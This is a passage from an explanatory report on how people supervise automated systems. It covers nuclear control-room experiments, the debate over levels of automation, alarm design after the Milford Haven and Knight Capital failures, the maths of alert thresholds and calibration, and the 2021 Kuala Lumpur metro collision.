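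Automation should warn operators before it reaches the limits of its competence. In the NRC's colour scheme, green means that conditions are those the automation was designed for, yellow means that they have begun to deviate, and red means that operators can no longer rely on the automation. At the waterworks, the signal would turn yellow as the river's cloudiness neared its limit, and the supervisor could start preparing the borehole. The scheme is easiest to apply to a controller with one well-defined task. O'Hara and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had a simple way to measure the reliability of automation that diagnoses faults or plans a response.

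Most of these recommendations rest on expert judgement and on research from other fields. O'Hara and colleagues found much less research on interface design than on trust or levels of automation, and many of the experiments they reviewed had used students doing fairly simple tasks. More information can also do harm. Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau compared two interfaces in a simulated nuclear control room, one of which gave operators more information about the automation. According to *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, this interface improved the operators' situation awareness and their trust in the automation. However, it did not improve their overall performance, and it made them worse at detecting disturbances in the plant, possibly because they had too much to watch. Designers therefore need to test whether people using a display find faults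 sooner, as well as whether they feel better informed.

### Students in a reactor simulator

The NRC set up its Human Performance Test Facility to gather evidence from nuclear tasks. In one experiment there, 45 students with no experience of running a plant worked through a 25-step emergency procedure for the loss of all alternating-current power. In 17 steps the students checked the state of an instrument or control, in four they watched an instrument for a change, and in four they operated a control. They also had to monitor 12 gauges and tap the label of any that fell below 20%, which happened ten times in each run.

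Every student did the procedure once by consent and once by exception. Under consent, the student had to approve or override the automation at each step. Under exception, the automation went ahead unless the student overrode it within a set time. Watkins and colleagues refer to the NRC's scale for both arrangements, but the NRC's level 4 requires approval for critical decisions, whereas the exception condition required none. That condition tested a veto with a time limit, which is closer to what Billings meant by exception.

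*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, published in the journal *Safety* in 2025, appears to report the same experiment, since it gives identical workload figures. The two publications should therefore count as one piece of evidence, and the table combines their results.

| Measure | By consent | By exception |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time, all tasks | 8.8 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
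| Time pressure, as students rated it (0 to 100) | 19 | 28 |
| Overall workload, as students rated it (0 to 100) | 22 | 25 |
| Gauge changes noticed | 59% | 65% |
| Time to respond to a gauge change | 12.5 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

The students responded to the gauges faster under exception, a difference that the *Safety* paper marks as significant but Watkins and colleagues do not. The students also felt more time pressure, probably because they had to track how long they had left to object. The differences in overall workload and in the share of gauge changes noticed were not statistically significant, and trust ratings hardly differed. Some brain and heart measurements pointed to a higher workload under exception, but speech and movement can disturb such measurements.

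Watkins and colleagues measured performance in this experiment only by response time. The automation gave a wrong answer at two of the 25 steps, but they did not report how often the students caught these errors, which is the result that matters most for safety. Students could also have responded quickly because they only glanced at a proposal and let it pass.

The *Safety* paper adds a comparison with an earlier group of students who did a similar procedure without automation. They rated their overall workload at 31, against 22 for students who used automation by consent. But the earlier group also worked on slightly different panels and did the steps grouped by type, so the automation may not account for the whole difference.

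A further experiment, with 31 students, used only consent, so it cannot compare levels, but it did record errors. In 20 of its 45 steps, the automation suggested a rate at which to change the plant's output, and the students had to approve rates below 50 megawatts a minute and reject higher ones. They were right 97% of the time. Because 18 of the 20 suggestions were sound, a student who approved everything unread would have scored 90%. The students averaged about half a mistake each over the 20 steps, so they must have rejected at least 73% of the unsafe suggestions. In the 17 checking steps, which had no simple numerical rule, they scored 94%. Two of the automation's answers in those steps were wrong, so approving everything would have scored 88%, and the students must have caught at least about half of the wrong answers.

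A high rate of correct decisions in any approval system means little without knowing how many proposals should have been rejected. The students scored well on the approvals but noticed only 58% of the gauge changes on the rest of the panel.

### Experiments with professionals

Students are a reasonable stand-in for operators on simple steps. In earlier experiments at the NRC's facility, novices and former operators reported comparable workloads when they followed rules or handled controls, once the researchers had simplified the panels for the novices. Researchers there have not compared the two groups' trust in the same way. Students also cannot show how an experienced crew diagnoses a fault that no procedure covers.

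Research on professional crews is scarce. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* reports their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators dealt with complex scenarios at four levels of procedure automation. The operators used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the plant's behaviour. The level of automation had no consistent relation to routine task performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with each level, and the effect was large.

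That is the opposite of the 2014 meta-analysis, where situation awareness usually fell as automation increased. Perhaps licensed operators use the time automation saves to look at the rest of the plant, while students have less idea where to look. But Jamieson and Skraaning do not report how the crews performed after the automation failed, which is when the laboratory experiments found some of the clearest harm. Their experiment casts doubt on the general claim that automation lowers awareness, but it does not show that crews recover well from a failure.

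Other nuclear experiments had mixed results. Watkins and colleagues cite one by Qing and colleagues in which automated procedures reduced workload, but also situation awareness, compared with paper ones. In another, by Jou and colleagues, automation reduced the workload of shutting down a reactor but not of resetting alarms. In a third, experienced operators preferred to reset alarms by hand, even though the automatic reset was faster and took less effort.

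### Do levels predict anything?

Jamieson and Skraaning think such conflicting results reflect a flaw in the very idea of levels of automation. Of the four experiments in the meta-analysis that included people other than students, one found that routine performance fell as automation increased, one found that it rose, and two found no relation. Their own study of licensed operators also found no relation. They suspect that removing those four experiments from the meta-analysis would make levels look like a better predictor, but only for tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

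They also report that people who tried to use levels of automation at work gave them up. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy, then found that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many ways. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody did. When Jamieson and colleagues worked on highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that represents them all, and whether this should be the job of one crew member or the whole crew. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels.

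Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, who had defended levels of automation while conceding that the experiments were inconsistent. By their account, Kaber considers levels convenient for designers, cites SAE's adoption of a scale for cars as evidence that they are useful, and hopes that finer distinctions will improve predictions. He also thinks researchers should be reluctant to discard levels before they have a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that 65 years of refinement have not made the predictions reliable, and that having no alternative does not make a poor prediction safe to use.

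Jamieson and Skraaning persuasively question whether the level of automation predicts how people will perform. Of the five experiments with professionals that they list, only one, with air traffic controllers, has a result for performance after people returned to manual control, and it found no relation to the level of automation. Designers therefore have almost no evidence from professionals that a crew will cope better with a failure at level 3 than at level 4. But a level can also describe a design without predicting human performance. SAE's level 4 means that the car must reach a safe fallback without help, and engineers can test that regardless of how well people supervise. Jamieson and Skraaning's evidence does not count against this use, although they doubt that so simplified a scale is a sound basis for design and regulation.

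### US rules for advanced reactors

American rules for conventional reactors require human operators, however capable the automation is. Licensed staff must be in the control room at all times unless the reactor is shut down or refuelling, according to Watkins and colleagues. In March 2026, the NRC announced Part 53, an alternative for new designs that bases more of the requirements on an analysis of each plant's risks. It is optional and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that developers can use analyses to propose how many licensed operators they need, and that some approaches would previously have required an exemption.

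Part 53 goes furthest for what it calls self-reliant-mitigation facilities, where "generally licensed" operators replace the individually licensed operators of a conventional plant. The law firm Perkins Coie describes these facilities as plants that meet the safety criteria without relying on human action for "credited event mitigation", meaning the measures that the safety case counts on to limit an accident. The NRC thus ties its requirements for operators to whether safety depends on what they do. However, the classification depends on the quality of the safety analysis, and an accident that the analysts overlooked might still need a skilled person.

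The rule also allows more autonomy in normal operation. Under load following, a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals about demand. K&L Gates notes that the older rules do not allow this, but Part 53 does with appropriate precautions. The output steps in the experiment with 31 students resembled load following, but a person approved every change. A plant that follows demand automatically would not need approval for each change, so a limit such as 50 megawatts a minute would have to be built into the control system.

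More changes may follow. In the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the agency is also working on a licensing framework for microreactors. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page proposal in July, and *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) described proposed changes in September that would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. A rule the NRC completed in October lets applicants use data from government demonstration reactors (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). Such data could help a developer show that a design works without human action.

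The position on remote operation is less clear. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, a summary of the final rule, lists remote operation and reduced staffing among the approaches that Part 53 allows. This does not permit any particular plant to operate remotely, and a developer would still have to show what happens when the connection fails. If the reactor stays safe without human action, losing the connection prevents the remote operator from adjusting output or restarting the plant. If the safety case depends on operator action, losing the connection removes part of the plant's protection, so the plant needs either someone on site or an automatic shutdown that works without the link.

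## Two failures of alerting at Milford Haven and Knight Capital

A remote operator can protect a plant only after learning that something is wrong, usually from an alert. Alerts can fail in opposite ways. At a Welsh refinery in 1994, two operators received far more alarms than they could read. At an American broker in 2012, an internal system emailed staff 97 times about a fault before the fault did any harm, and nobody acted.

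### Five hours at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven and started a fire in one of its units. Staff shut down much of the plant but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours later there was an explosion. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's safety regulator, investigated it.

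The trouble centred on the debutaniser, a heated column that separates butane from petrol. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists as one of the causes a valve on the column's outlet that was shut while the control system indicated it was open. Liquid kept flowing into the column and could not get out. As the pressure rose, relief valves released material to the flare, which burns off unwanted gas. The drum that catches liquid before it reaches the flame overfilled, and liquid entered a corroded pipe that could not take the load. The pipe broke, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the cloud exploded at 1:23 pm, injuring 26 people.

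In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. They had already faced what HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* calls a "barrage of alarms" for five hours. Each alarm reported a single reading that had crossed a limit. The operators would have had to piece together the cause from hundreds of these alarms while more arrived.

HSE found that the control panel's graphics did not give the operators the overview they needed. A display comparing the flow into and out of the debutaniser would have shown that liquid was building up, even though the valve's indicator was wrong.

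Earlier decisions had also made the plant more dependent on its operators. After a modification to the flare drum, someone had to intervene manually to empty it quickly, and HSE found that nobody had assessed the possible consequences of the change. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators had hours to do so, but they probably did not understand the danger well enough to give up production.

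### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, reconstructed the firm's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used an automated router called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012, it installed new code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, without testing whether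 the function still worked.

A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. An order with the flag would now trigger the new code on seven servers and the broken Power Peg on the eighth.

At about 8:01 on 1 August, early orders began to trigger an error, and an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails about it before the market opened at 9:30. Each email mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. The wording might not have alarmed them anyway, since Knight had abandoned Power Peg nine years earlier and they would expect it to be disabled.

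After the market opened, 212 customer orders triggered the old code, which sent out millions of orders because no signal stopped it once the customer orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

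Senior staff saw a large position building in one account as soon as trading began. But their monitoring tool generated no automatic alerts and did not display the accounts' limits, so they had to know already that this account's limit was $2 million. Heavy trading also delayed the tool and made its figures inaccurate. The account held positions from several sources, which made it harder to tell where the new ones came from.

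The technology team searched for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Power Peg was present on those servers too, so more orders now activated it. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software fault, but it was dangerous while SMARS was connected to the market. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

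People had almost an hour and a half to prevent the losses before the market opened, and practically no time afterwards. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. No one can read an alert and respond that quickly, so the limit needed to stop the trading automatically. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for its router, SMARS. Stopping it would have delayed customers' orders, a much smaller harm.

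The SEC found that either a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the event. It also noted that Knight had missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system without asking whether others could send erroneous orders. The firm agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

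### What deserves an alarm

Two documents shape much of current practice with industrial alarms. *Alarm Systems* (2024), which engineers know as EEMUA 191, is a guide from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users. ISA-18.2, whose 2016 edition is titled *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*, is a standard from the International Society of Automation.

ISA-18.2, as quoted in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, defines an alarm as a sound or visual signal of an "equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". HSE adds that every alarm should have a defined response, and that operators should have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. If the designers cannot name a response, they should send the information some other way. EEMUA 191 has separate categories for events,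 prompts and alerts, and uses the word "alert" more narrowly than most other fields do. At the waterworks, a finished filter rinse belongs in the log, where the supervisor can look it up.

Knight's emails had the opposite fault. They reported a condition that needed a response before 9:30, but the firm had not defined one. A useful alarm would have read something like "Server 8 is running old code. Disconnect it before the market opens." It should also have appeared once, with a count of the repeats, because the 97 emails came at an average of about 11 every ten minutes and a separate alarm for each would have created a new problem.

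Some alarms repeat because a reading hovers around its limit. ISA's *Basic alarm design* (2024) covers two remedies. With a deadband, an alarm that sounds when cloudiness rises above 1.0 clears only when cloudiness falls below, say, 0.9. With a delay, the reading must stay above the limit for a set time before the alarm sounds. A delay of 30 seconds would probably have prevented the waterworks supervisor's false alarm from an air bubble in filter 2. But a delay leaves less time to respond, which matters for a fault as fast as the stuck chlorine pump.

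### Rates, priorities and suppression

*Lead Process Safety Metrics: Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, collects alarm targets from ISA-18.2 and the previous edition of EEMUA 191. The targets are meant for large plants with a central control room, and other industries need to adjust them.

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
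|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, in steady running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long period, such as a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

The first target assumes that an operator takes ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, act and see the process recover. An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. If the two operators at Milford Haven had shared the alarms equally, each would have received about 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the ten-alarm threshold. A low average alarm rate can hide such a flood. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms while a plant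 is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they would be most useful.

Priorities help an operator choose what to do first. The usual method, according to *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, combines the severity of the consequences with the time available to respond. A slow leak that will ruin a pump by next week gets a low priority. About 80% of the alarms that sound should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. In practice, designers are tempted to mark too many as high, and the priority then gives an operator little help in choosing. In a dissertation that analysed alarm data from two companies, Hills found that the companies assigned high priority five to six times as often as the standards recommend.

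Even well-chosen alarms can cause an alarm flood, because one fault may set off many of them. Suppose pump 2 at the waterworks stops. Separate alarms then go off for the stopped pump, low flow, low pressure and a falling reservoir. The supervisor needs the first alarm, since the stopped pump caused the other problems. The control system can hide the other alarms while a standby pump starts, and keep them in the log.

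Such a rule needs a time limit. If the pressure is still low after three minutes, the low-pressure alarm should sound, because the pump may not be the only problem. The rule also depends on its signals being correct. If engineers at Milford Haven had hidden some of the debutaniser's alarms whenever its outlet valve appeared to be open, the false valve signal would have hidden the alarms that mattered.

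Operators can also silence an alarm themselves for a limited time, which engineers call shelving. This is useful when a broken sensor is waiting to be replaced. The alarm returns when the time runs out, even if everyone has forgotten about it.

### The chance that an alert is real

An alert can meet all these rules and still usually be false. How often it is false depends on three numbers. The base rate p is the share of checks in which there is real trouble, the hit rate h is the share of real troubles that trigger an alert, and the false alarm rate f is the share of trouble-free checks that trigger one. The probability that an alert is real is then:

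p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

The numerator counts true alerts, and the denominator counts all alerts. Suppose p is 0.001, h is 0.99 and f is 0.05. In 100,000 checks, there are 100 real problems, and 99 of them trigger an alert. The other 99,900 checks produce 4,995 false alarms. Only 99 of the 5,094 alerts are real, or about 2%, although the detector classifies about 95% of checks correctly.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help. Raising the hit rate to 100% would add one true alert and leave the probability that an alert is real at about 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise that probability to about 50%. When trouble is rare, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate for even half of the alerts to be real.

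A second instrument can do some of this. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, an alert that both instruments confirm has a 28% chance of being real. But two sensors in the same dirty pipe may fail together, in which case the second reading adds much less.

### When an alert is worth sending

An alert with a 2% chance of being real may still be worth sending. Let q be the probability of trouble, given everything the system has measured. If the system stays silent, the expected cost is q × C(miss), where C(miss) is the cost of missing a real problem. If it sends an alert, the expected cost is (1 − q) × C(false alarm), assuming that a true alert allows the supervisor to prevent the harm at negligible cost. The system should send the alert when silence would cost more:

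q × C(miss) > (1 − q) × C(false alarm)

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

q > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a false alarm costs £50 of the supervisor's time and a miss costs £4,950, an alert is worth raising when the probability of real trouble is above 50/5,000, or 1%. The 2% alert meets this threshold. The supervisor investigates about 50 false alarms for each real problem, at a total cost of about £2,500, which is less than the cost of one miss. When a miss could kill someone, the threshold will be far lower, so nearly all alerts may be false even when the designers have set it correctly.

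The formula holds only if someone always responds in time. If the supervisor prevents the harm in only a fraction r of the real cases, an alert is worth r times as much, and the threshold becomes C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + r × C(miss)). With r at one half, the threshold rises to 1.98%, just above the 1.94% chance that the alert in the example is real, so that alert is no longer worth sending. Once trading had begun at Knight, no alert could prevent the first losses, so r was zero. In such a case, the machine has to act by itself.

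The harm from a false alarm varies too. An unnecessary alert wastes a few minutes on a quiet morning, but during an upset it can distract the supervisor from a real alert. False alarms may also lower r if they teach people to respond slowly or not at all. Designers who count only the minutes spent on each false alarm will therefore set the threshold too low.

### Alerts from learned systems

A conventional alarm compares a reading with a limit set by an engineer. A learned system estimates q from many readings at once. It trains on past cases labelled by whether there was trouble. For each case, the model combines the readings into a score, which it converts into a probability. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, commonly −ln(x), where x is the probability the model gave to what happened. The penalty is 0.7 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%.

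The threshold formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that trouble occurs in about 2% of the cases the model gives a 2% probability. A flexible model can become overconfident during training. Once it classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can reduce the penalty further by pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1. It then gives similarly extreme probabilities to new cases, where it makes more mistakes.

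When the threshold is low, this kind of overconfidence causes misses. Suppose the model squares the true odds. A real chance of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, becomes odds of 1 to 2,401, or about 0.04%. If the threshold is 1%, the system sends no alert. The model reports 1% only when the real chance is about 9%, so the supervisor receives no alert for real chances between 1% and 9%. The model also exaggerates probabilities above 50%, but those cases would have triggered an alert anyway. The supervisor sees fewer false alarms and may conclude that the system has improved.

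Engineers can detect such errors by grouping the model's predictions on new cases and comparing each group with the actual outcomes. If the model has squared the odds, taking their square root corrects them. But rare troubles provide little evidence for this check. Among 1,000 cases with a true probability of 1%, chance alone could produce about 4 to 16 troubles, so an engineer could not tell a well-calibrated model from a moderately wrong one.

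Good calibration on past cases also does not guarantee good calibration in new conditions. A model trained on ten years without an oil spill may assign a high probability to a sheen on the river being harmless. The waterworks can reduce this risk by treating readings unlike any in the training data as outside the operating domain. It can also keep simple fixed alarms for the most serious dangers, so that safety does not depend on the model's estimate.

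### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alert, from reliance, which means trusting the system when it is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect, and misses should reduce reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether the two effects are really that separate.

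Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 test trials, the gauge went outside its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no aid. The others heard spoken alerts from an aid that was either perfect or prone to one kind of error, and they knew in advance which kind to expect.

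| Aid | Failures that triggered an alert | False alarms | Average response time to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 seconds |

The students with the false alarms did worst. They responded more slowly than students with no aid and were less accurate at telling failures from normal readings. They agreed with 93% of the true alerts, but apparently only after checking the gauge themselves. They also accepted 35% of the false ones. Students whose aid missed failures caught about 95% of those failures themselves, and they responded to its rare alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid did.

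False alarms also reduced reliance. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. They still did worse with the joystick during these silences than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more than misses to convince people that the whole system is unreliable, because people notice a false alarm at once but may notice a miss only later or never.

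These results do not mean that designers should prefer misses. The students expected the misses and had a fault to find in every second trial. In the 1993 complacency experiments, the computer's misses were less predictable, and people often missed the same faults. Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a study of cockpit traffic alerts, found that people did better with a system that gave four false alarms for every miss. It concluded that miss-prone systems harm performance and that higher false alarm rates can be justified. It also called for more research on "likelihood alerting", in which the alert indicates how probable the trouble is. A learned system could do this by marking an alert with a 2% probability of trouble differently from one with a 60% probability.

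False alarms are common in real air traffic control work. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of alerts about possible collisions between en route aircraft and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. Experts who reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period in West African upper airspace judged 313 of them false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024).

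Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry wolf effect in the records of 495 conflict alerts from American control centres. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded to them later. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The researchers concluded that the alerting software did not need substantial changes, though it could give more help with conflicts that are hard to visualise. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, found no link between a centre's false alert rate and aircraft coming too close together.

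The controllers were probably protected because they follow the traffic continuously on radar and can judge quickly whether an alert makes sense, whereas the students had to work out the state of a confusing gauge. Supervisors of level 4 systems may not have looked at the process for hours before an alert sounds, so the air traffic results offer them little reassurance. A company that runs many automated sites could repeat the comparison on its own records by checking whether supervisors respond more slowly to true alerts at the sites with the most false ones.

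## Driverless metros and the Kuala Lumpur collision of 2021

When a supervisor responds to an alert by taking over from the machine, the takeover can create new dangers. On a driverless metro, taking over may mean sending someone to drive a failed train by hand. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a train under manual control collided with an automatic train carrying 213 passengers.

### How a metro runs without drivers

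An unattended metro divides the driver's job between two systems. Automatic train operation accelerates and slows the train, stops it at the platform and works the doors. Automatic train protection limits how far and how fast each train may go, depending on the track and the train ahead, and applies the brakes if the train exceeds the limit. A fault in automatic train operation should therefore not be enough to cause a collision.

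The Seaside Line in Yokohama, Japan, is 10.8 km long. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) describes how it works. Cable loops along the track transmit a speed limit, and equipment on the train compares it with the actual speed and brakes if necessary. At each station, ground equipment sends the train its direction of travel and, once the train doors and platform gates have closed, the command to leave. Three controllers supervise the line. Two watch the trains and stations, and the third watches the power supply and other facilities. They can stop one train or all of them remotely.

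Many newer lines use radio instead. Each train reports its position, and computers send the train behind a limit on how close it may come. Trains can then run closer together, but if one stops reporting, the system has to treat the track around its last known position as occupied until somebody locates the train.

On a driverless train, nobody on board watches for people on the track. Platform doors keep most people off it. Where platforms are open, sensors or cameras can detect someone on the track and alert the control centre. A train at 60 km/h covers about 17 metres a second, so the same alert should also stop approaching trains before a controller looks at the picture. The controller then decides when it is safe to restart.

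When equipment on a train fails, controllers may be able to reset it remotely. If that does not work, they send someone to reset it on board and, if necessary, drive the train by hand. On some lines, this person spends most working days on other duties. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* describes staff who combine rapid response with helping passengers, watching over stations and light maintenance.

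### Extent and performance

UITP, the international association of public transport, counted 60 cities with at least one unattended metro line at the end of 2023 (*Global Metro Figures 2024*, 2025). The total length of these lines had grown by 75% since 2020 to 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro length. Shanghai had the longest unattended network, at 174 km. Riyadh has since opened six automated lines.

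Some of the best performance figures come from Paris, where the RATP Group converted Line 4 to unattended operation while it stayed in service. RATP Dev, the group's international arm, reports that the line's peak-hour service delivery rose from 91% to 102%, presumably meaning that it now runs slightly more trains than planned. Trespass incidents fell to zero in 2024, after platform screen doors were installed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Paris cut off-peak metro capacity by up to half but kept normal service on the automated Lines 1 and 14.

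RATP Dev sells its services to cities that are considering automation, so it has an interest in such results. The doors also explain the fall in trespassing better than the automation does, since a line with drivers can have doors too. None of these figures measures how often trains collide or passengers are hurt. Comparing accident rates on lines with and without drivers would give better evidence of safety, but UITP's statistics cover length, fleets and ridership, not accidents.

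### Twenty minutes on the Kelana Jaya line

The day after the Kuala Lumpur collision, Malaysia's transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, blamed negligence by the driver of the empty train, according to Daily Express' *LRT collision a result of driver negligence, train driven in wrong direction* (2021). A nine-member committee under the ministry's secretary-general, Isham Ishak, then investigated. On 10 June Wee presented the committee's findings, which also faulted the control centre, and its 23 recommendations. Selangor Journal's *LRT train collision* (2021) describes the recommendations.

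Each train on the Kelana Jaya line has two onboard units that communicate with the control centre. At 6:26 pm on 24 May 2021, one of Train 40's units failed. Staff emptied the train and it set off for the depot, still driving itself with the second unit. At 8:13 pm that unit failed too, and the train stopped automatically in a tunnel between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations. *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes* (Mohsen, 2021) reports that Wee called the double failure a coincidence.

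The control centre could no longer control Train 40. It told a hostler, a staff member who drives trains by hand, to reset both units and take the train south to Dang Wangi station, where it could return to automatic mode. Train 81 was behind Train 40 at KLCC with 213 passengers. To hold Train 81 there, the control centre used a manual route reservation, which keeps automatic trains off the stretch of track used by a manually driven train.

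The driver went north, towards KLCC. He was supposed to keep reporting the track section numbers so the controller could tell where he was and which way he was moving. He did not, and the controller did not ask for them. According to Mohsen, Wee said the control centre should have asked, and that conditions in the tunnel might have kept the driver from identifying the numbers.

According to Malay Mail (2021), the control centre held Train 81 for about ten minutes, then cleared it to leave without accurate confirmation that Train 40 was back in automatic mode. Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021) adds that Train 81 had received inaccurate information that Train 40 had departed. The two trains collided at 8:33 pm, 20 minutes after Train 40 had stopped. Sixty-four people went to hospital, six of them to intensive care. Bernama's *Improvement of LRT operations*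 (2021) later reported 47 serious and 166 minor injuries, a total equal to the number of passengers on Train 81.

The ministry's findings describe the sequence of events better than its causes. In Free Malaysia Today's *Report on LRT crash not deep enough, says expert* (2021), Rosli Azad Khan, a transport planning consultant, said that the investigators had not "really determined what exactly went wrong" in operations before the accident. He wanted the public to know which procedures staff had ignored.

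### What the takeover removed

Until the driver moved Train 40, one train stood in the tunnel and the other at a platform, and leaving them there would only have caused a delay. Once he started to drive, safety depended on what he and the controller did, because the takeover had replaced several automatic protections with manual ones.

| Protection in automatic mode | Replacement during manual driving | What happened on 24 May |
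|---|---|---|
| Onboard units report the train's position | The driver reports section numbers | He reported none, and the controller did not ask |
| The system sets the direction | The driver chooses the direction | He drove north instead of south |
| The system keeps other trains at a distance | The control centre reserves the route | It lifted the reservation too early |
| The system registers which trains are in automatic mode | The controller confirms that the reset has worked | Train 81 left without accurate confirmation |

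The collision required more than one of these errors. If Train 40 had gone south, it would have moved away from Train 81. If Train 81 had stayed at KLCC, Train 40's driver might have seen it in time to stop. Section numbers would probably have revealed the wrong direction while Train 81 was still at the platform.

The takeover also required people to do a job they seldom did. According to Selangor Journal, Isham said that everyone must understand the procedure for driving by hand because such failures are rare, and that staff should have had a checklist. Bainbridge warned that a person who takes over needs a little-practised skill when something has already gone wrong. In this case, the train was in a tunnel and had just failed twice.

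### Making takeover and handback safer

After the accident, the operator limited manual driving to 20 km/h. If a driver takes two seconds to react and the brakes slow the train by one metre per second every second, a train at 20 km/h stops in about 27 metres and one at 40 km/h in about 84. The limit therefore makes it much easier to stop within the distance that the driver can see, but it would not have slowed Train 81, which had no driver.

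The committee also wanted two drivers on any train under manual control in a tunnel, one of them acting as safety and compliance officer. A second person on board may notice at once that the train is going the wrong way. But on 24 May the controller was already in a position to check the driver's work and did not do so. A check by two people is strongest when each has separate evidence, because a second approval adds nothing if both accept the same mistaken message. For example, before lifting a route reservation, the system could require the driver to send the section number and a second controller to confirm the train's position from an independent source.

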